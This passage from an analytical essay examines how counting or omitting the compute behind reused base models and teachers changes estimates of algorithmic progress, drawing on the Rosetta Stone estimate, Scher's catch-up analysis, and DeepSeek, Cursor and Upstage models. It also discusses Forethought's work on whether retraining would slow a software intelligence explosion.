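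For fine-tuned models, which have been trained further on a smaller dataset, the researchers generally added the fine-tuning data to the pretraining data. This works like a full count as long as the model stays the same size. They excluded models that used distillation or pruning, models that look up text while running, and models whose design came from an automated search. The last rule would have excluded EfficientNet, the most efficient network in the ImageNet series.

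They excluded these models because they expected them to follow different scaling laws, with a different best balance between parameters and data, not because the teacher's compute is missing. The exclusions still keep the largest marginal gains out of the baseline.

Growth is a harder case because the formula has no term for a change in model size during training. Bu's grown 7-billion-parameter model nearly matched one trained at full size while using 4.6 times less compute. But the two models have the same N, the same D and nearly the same loss, so the formula would show no progress between them. Calculating FLM-101B's compute from its final size and total tokens would also overstate it by a factor of 3.6.

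Reusing a finished model can also bias the estimate upwards. According to Liew and colleagues' scaling law, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, then upcycled into a mixture-of-experts model and trained on 10 billion more, performs as well as a mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch on 16 billion. The upcycled model looks more efficient than the one trained from scratch if D includes only the 10 billion later tokens, but far less efficient if D also includes the original 100 billion.

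These problems probably had little influence on the 8-month figure. Growth was rare in large language models before 2024, and the figure excludes distillation, which was more common. This baseline is therefore close to a measure of training from scratch, though it neither explicitly includes nor excludes growth.

### What Epoch AI's database records

Epoch AI's conventions matter for the newer estimates because Scher takes compute figures from its database of AI models and three of the five people behind the Rosetta Stone estimate work there.

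Developers often don't report training compute, so the database staff have to estimate it, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains. Epoch AI labels each record by confidence. In early 2025, "Confident" meant accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels now refer to 90% confidence intervals.

Epoch AI's database has a "Base model" field, which names the model that a developer fine-tuned to make the new one. According to Epoch AI's documentation, this field has an entry for 709 of 3,731 models, or 19%. The 2024 edition of the *Epoch Database Guide* also lists a field for fine-tuning compute. With both fields filled in, a user could separate the compute used for fine-tuning from the compute used to train the base model.

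It is less clear whether the main figure for a fine-tuned model includes the compute used to train its base model. Epoch AI's comparison of training compute in China and elsewhere excludes models fine-tuned separately from another model, such as Med-PaLM, "to avoid duplicating training compute data". Med-PaLM's entry would duplicate nothing if it covered only its own fine-tuning, so it presumably counts all or nearly all of the compute, including the base model's.

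The definition of the "Base model" field mentions only fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether an upcycled or grown model counts. A student model that starts from random weights has no base model, even if it learned everything from a teacher. The teacher's training is probably also left out of the compute figure, because a study by Epoch AI of companies' research spending describes that figure as the compute of a model's training run.

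The marginal and full counts for Apertus 1.5 differ by a factor of 8.5, far more than even the threefold margin that "Confident" used to mean. Two people could therefore each record an accurate count for that model and still disagree by more than the label allows.

### The Rosetta Stone estimate

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models score close to zero and later ones get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

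score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and s sets how steep the curve is for a given benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores together gives a capability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark, without using any information about compute or dates.

Compute comes in at the next step:

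capability = k × ln F + b

Here F is the compute of the final training run, k is the capability gained from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, assuming that the models in each generation shared a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

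The estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. The yearly factor is 4× with k from Llama 2 alone and 20× with k from Llama 3.1. It falls to 2.7× when k is estimated from every model with a known compute figure. The researchers expect this last method to underestimate the rate, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, and the method attributes some of the algorithmic gain to compute.

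The main analysis excludes distilled models because it was meant to measure how capability relates to the compute of the final run, and teachers and synthetic data add compute from outside that run. Under the formula used there, understating a model's compute by a factor of 34, as a marginal count does for DistilBERT, raises its b by 0.168 × ln 34 = 0.59, or about two years of progress at the measured rate.

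Distillation could also distort k. If a family's small models learned from its largest one, they would be more capable than their own compute could explain. The difference in capability between small and large models would then be smaller, making k too low and the estimated rate of progress too high. Llama 3.1 shows this pattern, and Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of its low k. But as far as they know, its smaller models were not distilled, and they have no other explanation.

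In an appendix, they repeat the analysis with distilled models included and get about 5× a year, which is indistinguishable from 6× given the uncertainty. This suggests that the exclusion doesn't matter much for their question, but it isn't a clean test. Adding distilled models also added a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to the calculation of k, and the main rate follows the most capable models, while many of the distilled ones are probably smaller, weaker versions of those.

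The main analysis may include some distilled models, because companies often don't say whether they distilled a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues also think most recent models trained on some synthetic data, but they don't know how much and found no obvious threshold for excluding a model on that basis. The comparison is therefore between data with and without the known distilled models, and both versions may contain many unknown ones.

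### Measuring catch-up directly

Scher argues that measures of how quickly developers catch up should include distilled models, because developers will by default use existing models to help train new ones. Scher notes exceptions, since a company can restrict who uses its models and for what.

The argument depends on the distinction between catch-up and frontier progress. Catch-up is easier to measure because measuring it requires only release dates, scores and compute estimates for existing models. Measuring frontier progress would require comparing today's largest models with models trained at the same scale using old methods, which nobody has trained. Researchers usually train smaller models with the old methods instead and extrapolate, much as the Rosetta Stone estimate does with the Llama families.

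Either rate could be faster. A company catching up can use distillation, knows that the goal is achievable, and may know something about how the leader achieved it. But extra compute might bring sharply diminishing returns at the frontier. Better algorithms would then be very valuable there, because achieving the same gains without them would take an enormous increase in compute.

To measure catch-up, Scher used the Intelligence Index from the company Artificial Analysis, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, Scher found the first model to reach it and every later model that did so with less compute than any before. A line through these record-setting models gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. The table shows the results for the scores that Scher weighted most heavily.

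| Score to reach | Record-setting models | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |

The median over all the scores is 16× a year. A weighted average of their logarithms gives 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×. Without the score of 45, the weighted average would be about 25×. Scher's best guess, which takes other evidence into account, is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

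Two Alibaba models can be used to check these trend estimates. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B performed better with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about one-eleventh as much. At that pace, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about 47-fold in a year. But if Qwen3-30B-A3B learned from a larger model's outputs, its figure leaves out the compute used to train that larger model.

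The method is unusually sensitive to compute figures that are too low, because a model with an understated figure is likely to set a record, while one with an overstated figure usually sets no record and so doesn't affect the line. Suppose a model reaches some score with 10²⁴ FLOP. A year later, its developer trains it with another 10²³ FLOP and releases it as a new model with a slightly higher score. If the database records only the new compute, the line shows a tenfold fall in compute in a year. If it records the total of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the new model sets no record and the line doesn't change.

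Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200× because the compute entries for a few models, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B, were wrong. Scher corrected the entries but doesn't say what caused the errors. Leaving out an earlier stage of training would produce this kind of outlier.

Ho, Denain and colleagues had tried nearly the same method in an appendix. Their results ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, and they considered the method unreliable. For instance, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or more than 200 million, over a year. Scher replies that the main Rosetta Stone estimate uses even fewer models, because k comes from only twelve.

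### Objections to the catch-up estimate

Rohin Shah, who also worked on the Rosetta Stone estimate, criticised Scher's estimate in the discussion under the post. Shah first argued that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Many people believe their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and it is easy to improve on an inefficient model. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that the claim had been wrong, but pointed out that this was a large change in the average from removing two models.

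Shah's related suggestion to measure catching up with efficient developers separately from catching up with inefficient ones still seems right, since a single average describes neither. Efficient developers are hard to include because companies such as OpenAI often keep their compute secret. If there were a reliable compute figure for OpenAI's o1, it might have replaced Grok 3 as the first model to reach its score, and the later fall in compute would look less steep.

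Shah also thinks later models have benchmark advantages that don't reflect better training. Developers optimise for popular tests, and test questions leak into training data. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, which improves their scores by using more compute every time they run. Scher counts reasoning as algorithmic progress, while Shah replies that training compute is then no longer a good measure of the resources a capability requires.

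Neither Scher nor Shah argued that a catch-up estimate should leave out distilled models, and they agreed that 3× a year is too low for such an estimate. Their forecasts were also close. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the index with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later a model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, and Shah predicted about 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold reduction. The forecasts cover only the compute used to train the new model, so a distilled model could fulfil them regardless of how much compute was used to train its teacher.

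Scher's compute figures mostly leave out post-training as well. Scher believes that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of the models, so adding it would hardly change the rates. But developers often train on a stronger model's answers during post-training. For models trained this way, the estimate includes the benefit of that training but leaves out both the compute it used and the compute that went into the stronger model.

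*AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, includes several pieces from 2026 on topics such as distillation and the automation of research. None has a new yearly rate in its title. In a November 2025 article on the list, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that the debate over AI-driven software progress relies on shaky data and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

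### What experiments can isolate

Gundlach and colleagues used experiments to explain the historical baseline. The 8-month trend implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023. No pair of models in the historical data shows a gain that large, and Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that correcting for biases in the data could reduce the total about tenfold.

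In one study, researchers trained small language models and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the network represents word order. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, predicts a total gain of 21.7×, but the savings overlapped, so a model with all the improvements was only 7.9× as efficient as the LSTM.

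Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 and adding published estimates for a few other methods accounts for a gain of 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the Transformer and the better balance between model size and amount of data that researchers adopted in 2022. Both save more compute at larger scales.

If a method saves more at larger scales, its measured gain rises every year just because training runs get bigger. The compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and in a trend fitted to dates, this growth can look like a steady stream of inventions. The same could happen with model growth if it improves the scaling exponent. With the 5% improvement from the earlier example, the gain would grow by a factor of 4.1^0.05 ≈ 1.07 a year, or about 7%, without any change in the method.

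The measured gain also depends on the reference, as the mixture-of-experts example showed. A growth method could show a gain over full-size training but none over an older growth method, and both results would be correct.

Gundlach and colleagues tested no components that reuse a trained model, but their experimental design would also work for model growth. An experimenter would train one set of models from scratch and grow another set from trained source models under the same conditions. Repeating this at several sizes would show whether the gain changes with scale. Because the experimenter would know how much compute went into the source models, they could report both the marginal count, which excludes that compute, and the full count, which includes it. Testing growth together with other improvements would show how much of the gain remains when developers already use those improvements.

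Historical data can't isolate the compute saved by reusing models, because published models differ in so many ways at once. In the fit by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, loss falls roughly in proportion to compute to the power −1/20. The 1.55× gain from stacking would therefore lower the loss by about 2%, or 0.065 for a model with a loss of 3. The fit's typical error for a model outside its data is about 0.22. Distinguishing the gain from zero would take roughly (2 × 0.22/0.065)² ≈ 46 grown models, assuming their errors are independent. Far fewer have been published, and their compute figures may not follow the same convention.

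The Transformers in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so applying the results to large models requires extrapolating far beyond the sizes tested.

An experiment also measures only how much a method can save, while a yearly trend depends on when developers start using it. Gundlach and colleagues face this problem with the better balance of model size and data, because it isn't clear which balance many developers used before 2022. The problem is worse for model growth, because the leading companies publish so little about whether they use it.

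## How much the choice changes estimated rates and forecasts

A yearly rate of progress is a slope, so it doesn't change if every compute figure in a dataset is too low by the same factor. Leaving out source models' compute therefore distorts a trend only when the omitted share changes over time.

### A one-time gain

Suppose developers adopt planned stacking at some point in a five-year window, and it gives the 1.55× gain described earlier for a 7-billion-parameter model. Spread evenly over the window, that gain is

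1.55^(1/5) ≈ 1.09

or 9% a year. If the measured fall in compute was 3× a year, it would have been 3/1.09 ≈ 2.75× without stacking. The halving time would have been 8.2 months instead of 7.6.

Stacking raises efficiency once and does not change the rate of progress afterward. If the 3× annual rate continues for another five years, compute needs will fall 243-fold, compared with 157-fold at 2.75×. The forecasts differ by a factor of 1.55 because extending the 3× rate means assuming that developers will find another improvement as good as stacking. They may well do so, since ordinary algorithmic progress is also a series of one-off inventions.

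### A chain of ever larger models

Now suppose a company uses four times as much new compute for each generation and builds each model from the last. If the newest model took 1 unit, the whole chain took

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 ≈ 1.33 units.

The factor settles at a constant, as in Barnett's model. The marginal count is too low by a factor of 1.33 in every generation, so it gives the same trend as the full count.

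The start of the chain is a small exception, because the factor climbs there from 1 to 1.25 and then 1.31. If a five-year dataset begins with the company's first model, the marginal count adds as much as 6% a year to the measured rate of progress. This effect is smaller than that of stacking and disappears once the chain is established.

### Several releases from one base

The error can be much larger when a company keeps updating the same base model (one that has finished pretraining but not the later phases), as DeepSeek did with V3. According to DeepSeek, the V3.1 base was made by training the original V3 base on 630 billion tokens of longer documents and another 209 billion tokens of still longer ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a further 946 billion tokens of continued pretraining.

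The original run's size comes from a less direct source. Shopot's *DeepSeek V3.1 Base*, a model listing, gives 14.8 trillion tokens and 37 billion active parameters. The token figure apparently describes the original run without the later additions. With these numbers, the 6ND formula gives the following estimates for pretraining:

| Model | New tokens | Marginal count | Full count |
|---|---|---|---|
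| V3 | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V3.1 | 0.84 trillion | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V3.2 | 0.95 trillion | 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

V3.2 came out about a year after V3 and was a stronger model. Pretraining compute fell 16-fold in that year on the marginal count but rose by 12% on the full count.

Counting post-training compute narrows the gap but doesn't close it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining budget. If that means 10% of the original run, post-training took at least 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the continued pretraining did. Adding that amount to V3.2's figures changes the 16-fold fall to a sixfold fall and the 12% rise to a 22% rise. A complete count would also include the compute used for the specialist models that DeepSeek trained from the same base to generate data for the final model.

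The marginal count gives an especially odd result for V3.2-Exp, an experimental version that DeepSeek built to process long inputs with less compute, not to improve performance. DeepSeek gave the model a new attention mechanism that attends to only a selection of earlier tokens, applied the same post-training as before, and found that it performed about as well as its predecessor. If training the predecessor from scratch would take all 15.6 trillion tokens in its training history, the marginal gain is more than 16×.

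The marginal counts for V3.1 and V3.2 are nearly equal, so the count drops sharply only once, between the first full run and the first continuation. In a dataset covering many companies, however, the error keeps growing as the share of continuations rises. It shrinks when companies train new bases, because the marginal count then jumps back up. Fitting the trend line only to new bases avoids most of the error.

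Scher's catch-up estimate is especially sensitive to compute figures that are too low, but at least one of its figures, the one for V3.2-Exp, doesn't seem to be. At 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it is close to the full count in the table and about 18 times the marginal count, so it almost certainly includes the original V3 run.

### When reuse becomes common partway through the data

Suppose a dataset covers six years in which methods improve by 3× a year. Everyone trains from scratch for the first three years, then reuses a model for the last three. If the marginal count for a reused model is a quarter of the compute that training from scratch would take, counted compute drops fourfold at the switch, in addition to the yearly improvement.

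| How the analyst measures the rate | Measured fall in compute per year |
|---|---|
| First and last models only | 3 × 4^(1/6) ≈ 3.8× |
| Straight line fitted through all six years | 3 × 4^(1/4) ≈ 4.2× |
| Separate lines for each half | 3× |

The fitted line gives a worse estimate than the two end points because a step in the middle of the data puts the early points high and the late points low, which tilts the line. A step near either end would tilt it less. The calculation assumes evenly spaced models and a line fitted to the logarithm of compute.

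Fitting the trend separately before and after the step recovers the true rate, but the analyst has to know when the step happened. A dataset that records each model's base would make it possible to date the step and to fit the trend with and without reused models. If planned growth caused the step and the full count confirmed the saving, the step would be real progress, but it would still be a mistake to project it forward as a yearly rate.

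### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Among recent models, DeepSeek's V3 family and the Composer models from Cursor, the code editor company, are both clear cases of several releases from one base, though with very different proportions.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor chose it by testing how well candidate models predicted its own code, what they knew about programming and how well they tracked a program's state, and by considering how efficiently they would run. Cursor then continued pretraining the model, mostly on code, and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning.

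Cursor didn't name the base model when it released Composer 2. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source Kimi K2.5* (2026), the base became known only after Kimi employees examined the model. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, then said the base accounted for about a quarter of the total. The Decoder describes this as a quarter of the pretraining, but Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, quotes Robinson's post as referring to "the compute spent on the final model". If Digital Applied's version is right, the marginal count would be too low by a factor of 1/0.75 = 1.33.

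Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that the model started from the same Kimi checkpoint as the previous release. Cursor puts its own training at 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute, so the marginal count is too low by a factor of only 1/0.85 = 1.18. If the percentages for both releases measure the same kind of compute, Cursor's new compute rose 1.9-fold between them and the total rose 1.7-fold. The marginal count would then make progress look slightly slower, the opposite of the error for DeepSeek. The error depends on how much new training each release gets, and Cursor's releases got several times as much as their base did.

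Other developers adapt a base model to a language or region. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes an Arabic model made by further training Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a trillion tokens of continued pretraining for Singapore and Southeast Asia.

Training from random or almost random weights is also still common. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes a model with 250 billion parameters, of which only 5.69 billion (2.3%) came from its predecessor. The new design used a different mix of attention layers and 320 experts instead of 128, so most of the old weights did not fit. In a test with a 200-billion-parameter version, the inherited weights cut the tokens needed to reach a given loss from 21.5 billion to 12.6 billion, a marginal gain of 1.7×.

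That test was much shorter than the main run of about 12 trillion tokens. If the head start stayed at 8.9 billion tokens, it would save less than 0.1% of the full run, though the advantage was still growing when the test ended. The report adds that, to Upstage's knowledge, other developers' recent large models with this kind of mixed attention were all trained from scratch.

Solar Open 2 relies much more on earlier models' outputs than on their weights. About 60% of its main training mixture is synthetic text. A dataset that recorded only inherited weights would treat it as trained almost from scratch.

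The evidence for the leading closed companies is indirect. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI made GPT-5 by scaling up post-training on a model smaller than GPT-4.5, and that doing the same with a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University describes a trade-off between pretraining, post-training and running finished models. The article adds that the trade-off had not favoured pretraining during the previous year.

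A company that concentrates on post-training has good reason to release several models from one base. But a smaller model can also be a new base, so Epoch AI's account doesn't establish whether GPT-5 had a new one. Epoch AI expected the shift toward post-training to be temporary, and its best guess was that later GPT models would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

Training compute is often hard to trace, even for open models. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 entries from 17 families of open models against 24 criteria. Only two met the criterion for reporting the final training run's compute. Some others gave processor hours or a budget, but without enough detail to meet the criterion.

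Later releases also sometimes omit documentation that earlier ones included. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases, Islam and Zaman found ten cases in which a model family stopped meeting a compute criterion and six in which it started to. OLMo 3, from an unusually open family, lost credit for documenting both its final training compute and the other models it depended on. A full count requires both facts for every model in the chain.

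These examples show that a marginal count would misstate the compute of some recent model families by an order of magnitude and others hardly at all. They aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how large a jump, if any, reuse has caused in the overall trend.

### Matching the count to the question

A forecast of how much compute a newcomer needs depends on which existing models the newcomer can use. The developers of Fanar 2.0 estimated that training a competitive 27-billion-parameter model from scratch would take 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than their budget allowed. Because they could download Gemma, the marginal count was the right measure of the compute they needed. A newcomer with no access to existing models would need the smaller of the full count and the compute for training from scratch. If it isn't clear which models will stay available, a forecast should give both figures.

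The marginal count also suits an established company's next model, as long as the company keeps its current base model, but that can change suddenly. Cursor says it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. If that means ten times the total behind Composer 2.5, Cursor's new compute will jump almost twelvefold (10/0.85) rather than tenfold, because Moonshot will no longer supply 15% of the training. A forecast that extended the trend from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5 would miss this jump.

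Effective compute raises a different problem because it combines growth in physical training compute with growth in algorithmic efficiency. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research organisation Forethought, says that effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Both growth rates have to count compute from reused models the same way to avoid the double counting described earlier.

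The cases above give a sense of the possible errors. Suppose physical compute grows 4× a year and methods improve by 3×, so that effective compute grows 12×:

| Error in the algorithmic rate | Error in effective compute after five years | Equivalent time at 12× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a single 1.55× gain as a trend (3× instead of 2.75×) | 1.55× | 2 months |
| Extending a fourfold step as a trend (4.2× instead of 3×) | 5.7× | 8 months |

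Two months is negligible compared with the uncertainty in the published rates, but eight months might matter to someone forecasting when a particular capability will arrive. The worst errors would come from applying a single family's marginal figures to the whole field. For example, the 16-fold fall from V3 to V3.2 looks like two and a half years of progress at 3× a year.

### Would retraining slow an acceleration?

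If AI systems could do all AI research, they might improve their own software, become better researchers and then improve it faster. Forethought calls this fast, accelerating progress a software intelligence explosion. One objection is that each new generation of models must be trained from scratch, which takes about three months for a leading model, so training time would limit progress even if research sped up.

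In a tentative research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the conclusion is that retraining would slow the acceleration but not prevent it. The first argument goes like this:

1. Without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. This is a very uncertain median estimate.
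2. With retraining, the whole cycle runs twice as fast only if training also takes half as long.
3. Developers can halve training time by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model on half the compute.
4. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, which takes about 20% longer.

The extra doubling matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If the pace would have doubled after one doubling of efficiency, retraining means it takes two. Step 3 also assumes that a run with half the compute takes half the time, which isn't guaranteed.

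Forethought then simulated the process, starting with a model that took 100 days and 10²⁹ FLOP to train, at a time when software is improving about ten times as fast as today. In the simulation, capabilities grow without limit after about 5 months if there is no retraining, and after about 16 months if there is. In reality, some limit would stop this growth. If the first training run takes 30 days instead of 100, retraining roughly doubles the time rather than tripling it.

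These delays are much larger than 20% because the simulation begins with fast progress and long training runs. In the first argument, developers can shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. The simulation's starting point is more realistic if full automation arrives suddenly.

The slower simulation assumes that developers reuse models. It devotes half of the available compute to what Forethought calls continuous retraining, which adds to the 10²⁹ FLOP already spent instead of starting again from random weights. This is Barnett's equation with full carry-over. The 16-month estimate therefore doesn't apply to a world where developers train every generation from scratch. Forethought mentions that Ege Erdil has built a version of the model for that case.

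The simulation's figures allow a rough estimate of the inherited training's value. Retraining gets 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a day. After 60 days, better methods make each operation worth four of the original ones. Training from scratch would then take 10²⁹/(4 × 5 × 10²⁶) = 50 days to match the original model, if methods stopped improving. By day 200, the running total is 1.3 × 10³⁰, of which the original run makes up 8%. (Forethought's text gives 100-fold growth in the total by then, but its table gives 13-fold.) Reuse could therefore save weeks early on, when a delay also holds up the research, but it contributes little later.

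Full carry-over is a strong assumption, and recent models give mixed evidence for it. DeepSeek added a new attention mechanism to an existing model by training on only about 6% as many tokens as the original run. Upstage changed more of its model's design at once and had to retrain nearly all of the parameters. Some advances can evidently be added to an existing model with little training, while others need a new model. How much retraining would affect an acceleration depends on which kind of advance AI researchers would find.

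Some improvements need no retraining, such as better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model. Forethought's faster simulation applies to these, and perhaps to fine-tuning. If these gains were large, progress could be very fast even with long training runs.

### Fixed compute and scale-dependent methods

A software intelligence explosion would have to happen without much growth in hardware, but past rates of progress come from a period when compute grew quickly. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses experiments by Gundlach and colleagues to estimate how much this difference matters. With the actual growth in compute, methods became about 21,400 times as efficient, doubling in efficiency about every 7 months, compared with a 155-fold gain and a doubling about every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the gain at constant compute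 came from a single change, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

The evidence most obviously suggests that progress would be slower if compute stopped growing, but Forethought points out that it can also support expecting faster progress. If larger scales make new kinds of improvement possible, an acceleration that began with much larger computers could benefit from methods that don't work today. The past rate could therefore overstate or understate future progress.

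Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, also argues that the most important methods need a lot of compute to develop and test. In a model with 165 million parameters, Josephson's team combined three improvements that work at any scale and gained about 3.5×, while the Transformer gives 10× to 50× at large scale. Josephson reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who thinks researchers could extrapolate from small experiments and notes that progress hasn't slowed even though few runs reach the largest scale. Josephson replies that the leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced processors.

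Reused models could reduce the compute needed for some of those experiments. Before training Composer 2, Cursor tested its continued-pretraining recipe on an existing 30-billion-parameter model, using three different amounts of compute. The versions with lower loss later did better in reinforcement learning. Cursor could run this test without pretraining a model of that size. The approach works for improvements that a developer can add to a finished model, but not for a new design that has to be trained from random weights.

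Forethought also thinks reinforcement learning probably works better on larger and longer-trained models, though the evidence isn't conclusive. If so, some of the gains from post-training come from the compute used to train the base model, but a marginal count would attribute all the gains to the new method.

If compute per training run stays constant, reuse alone can't keep total compute growing at a steady rate. Suppose methods don't improve and each model builds on all the training behind the previous one. The total compute behind the newest model then rises from 1 unit to 2, 3 and 4, so growth slows from 100% to 50% to 33%. In Forethought's simulation, progress accelerates because each operation becomes more effective, not because past training accumulates.

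Even this slowing growth could undermine a limit on training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap them at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict research, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If most past gains depended on growing scale, the cap would stay effective longer than that figure suggests, and research restrictions would be less necessary. But the cap would also have to count the compute used to train reused models, as the EU's threshold does. DeepSeek-V3.2's continued pretraining took about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the proposed cap, but the whole chain of training behind the model took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
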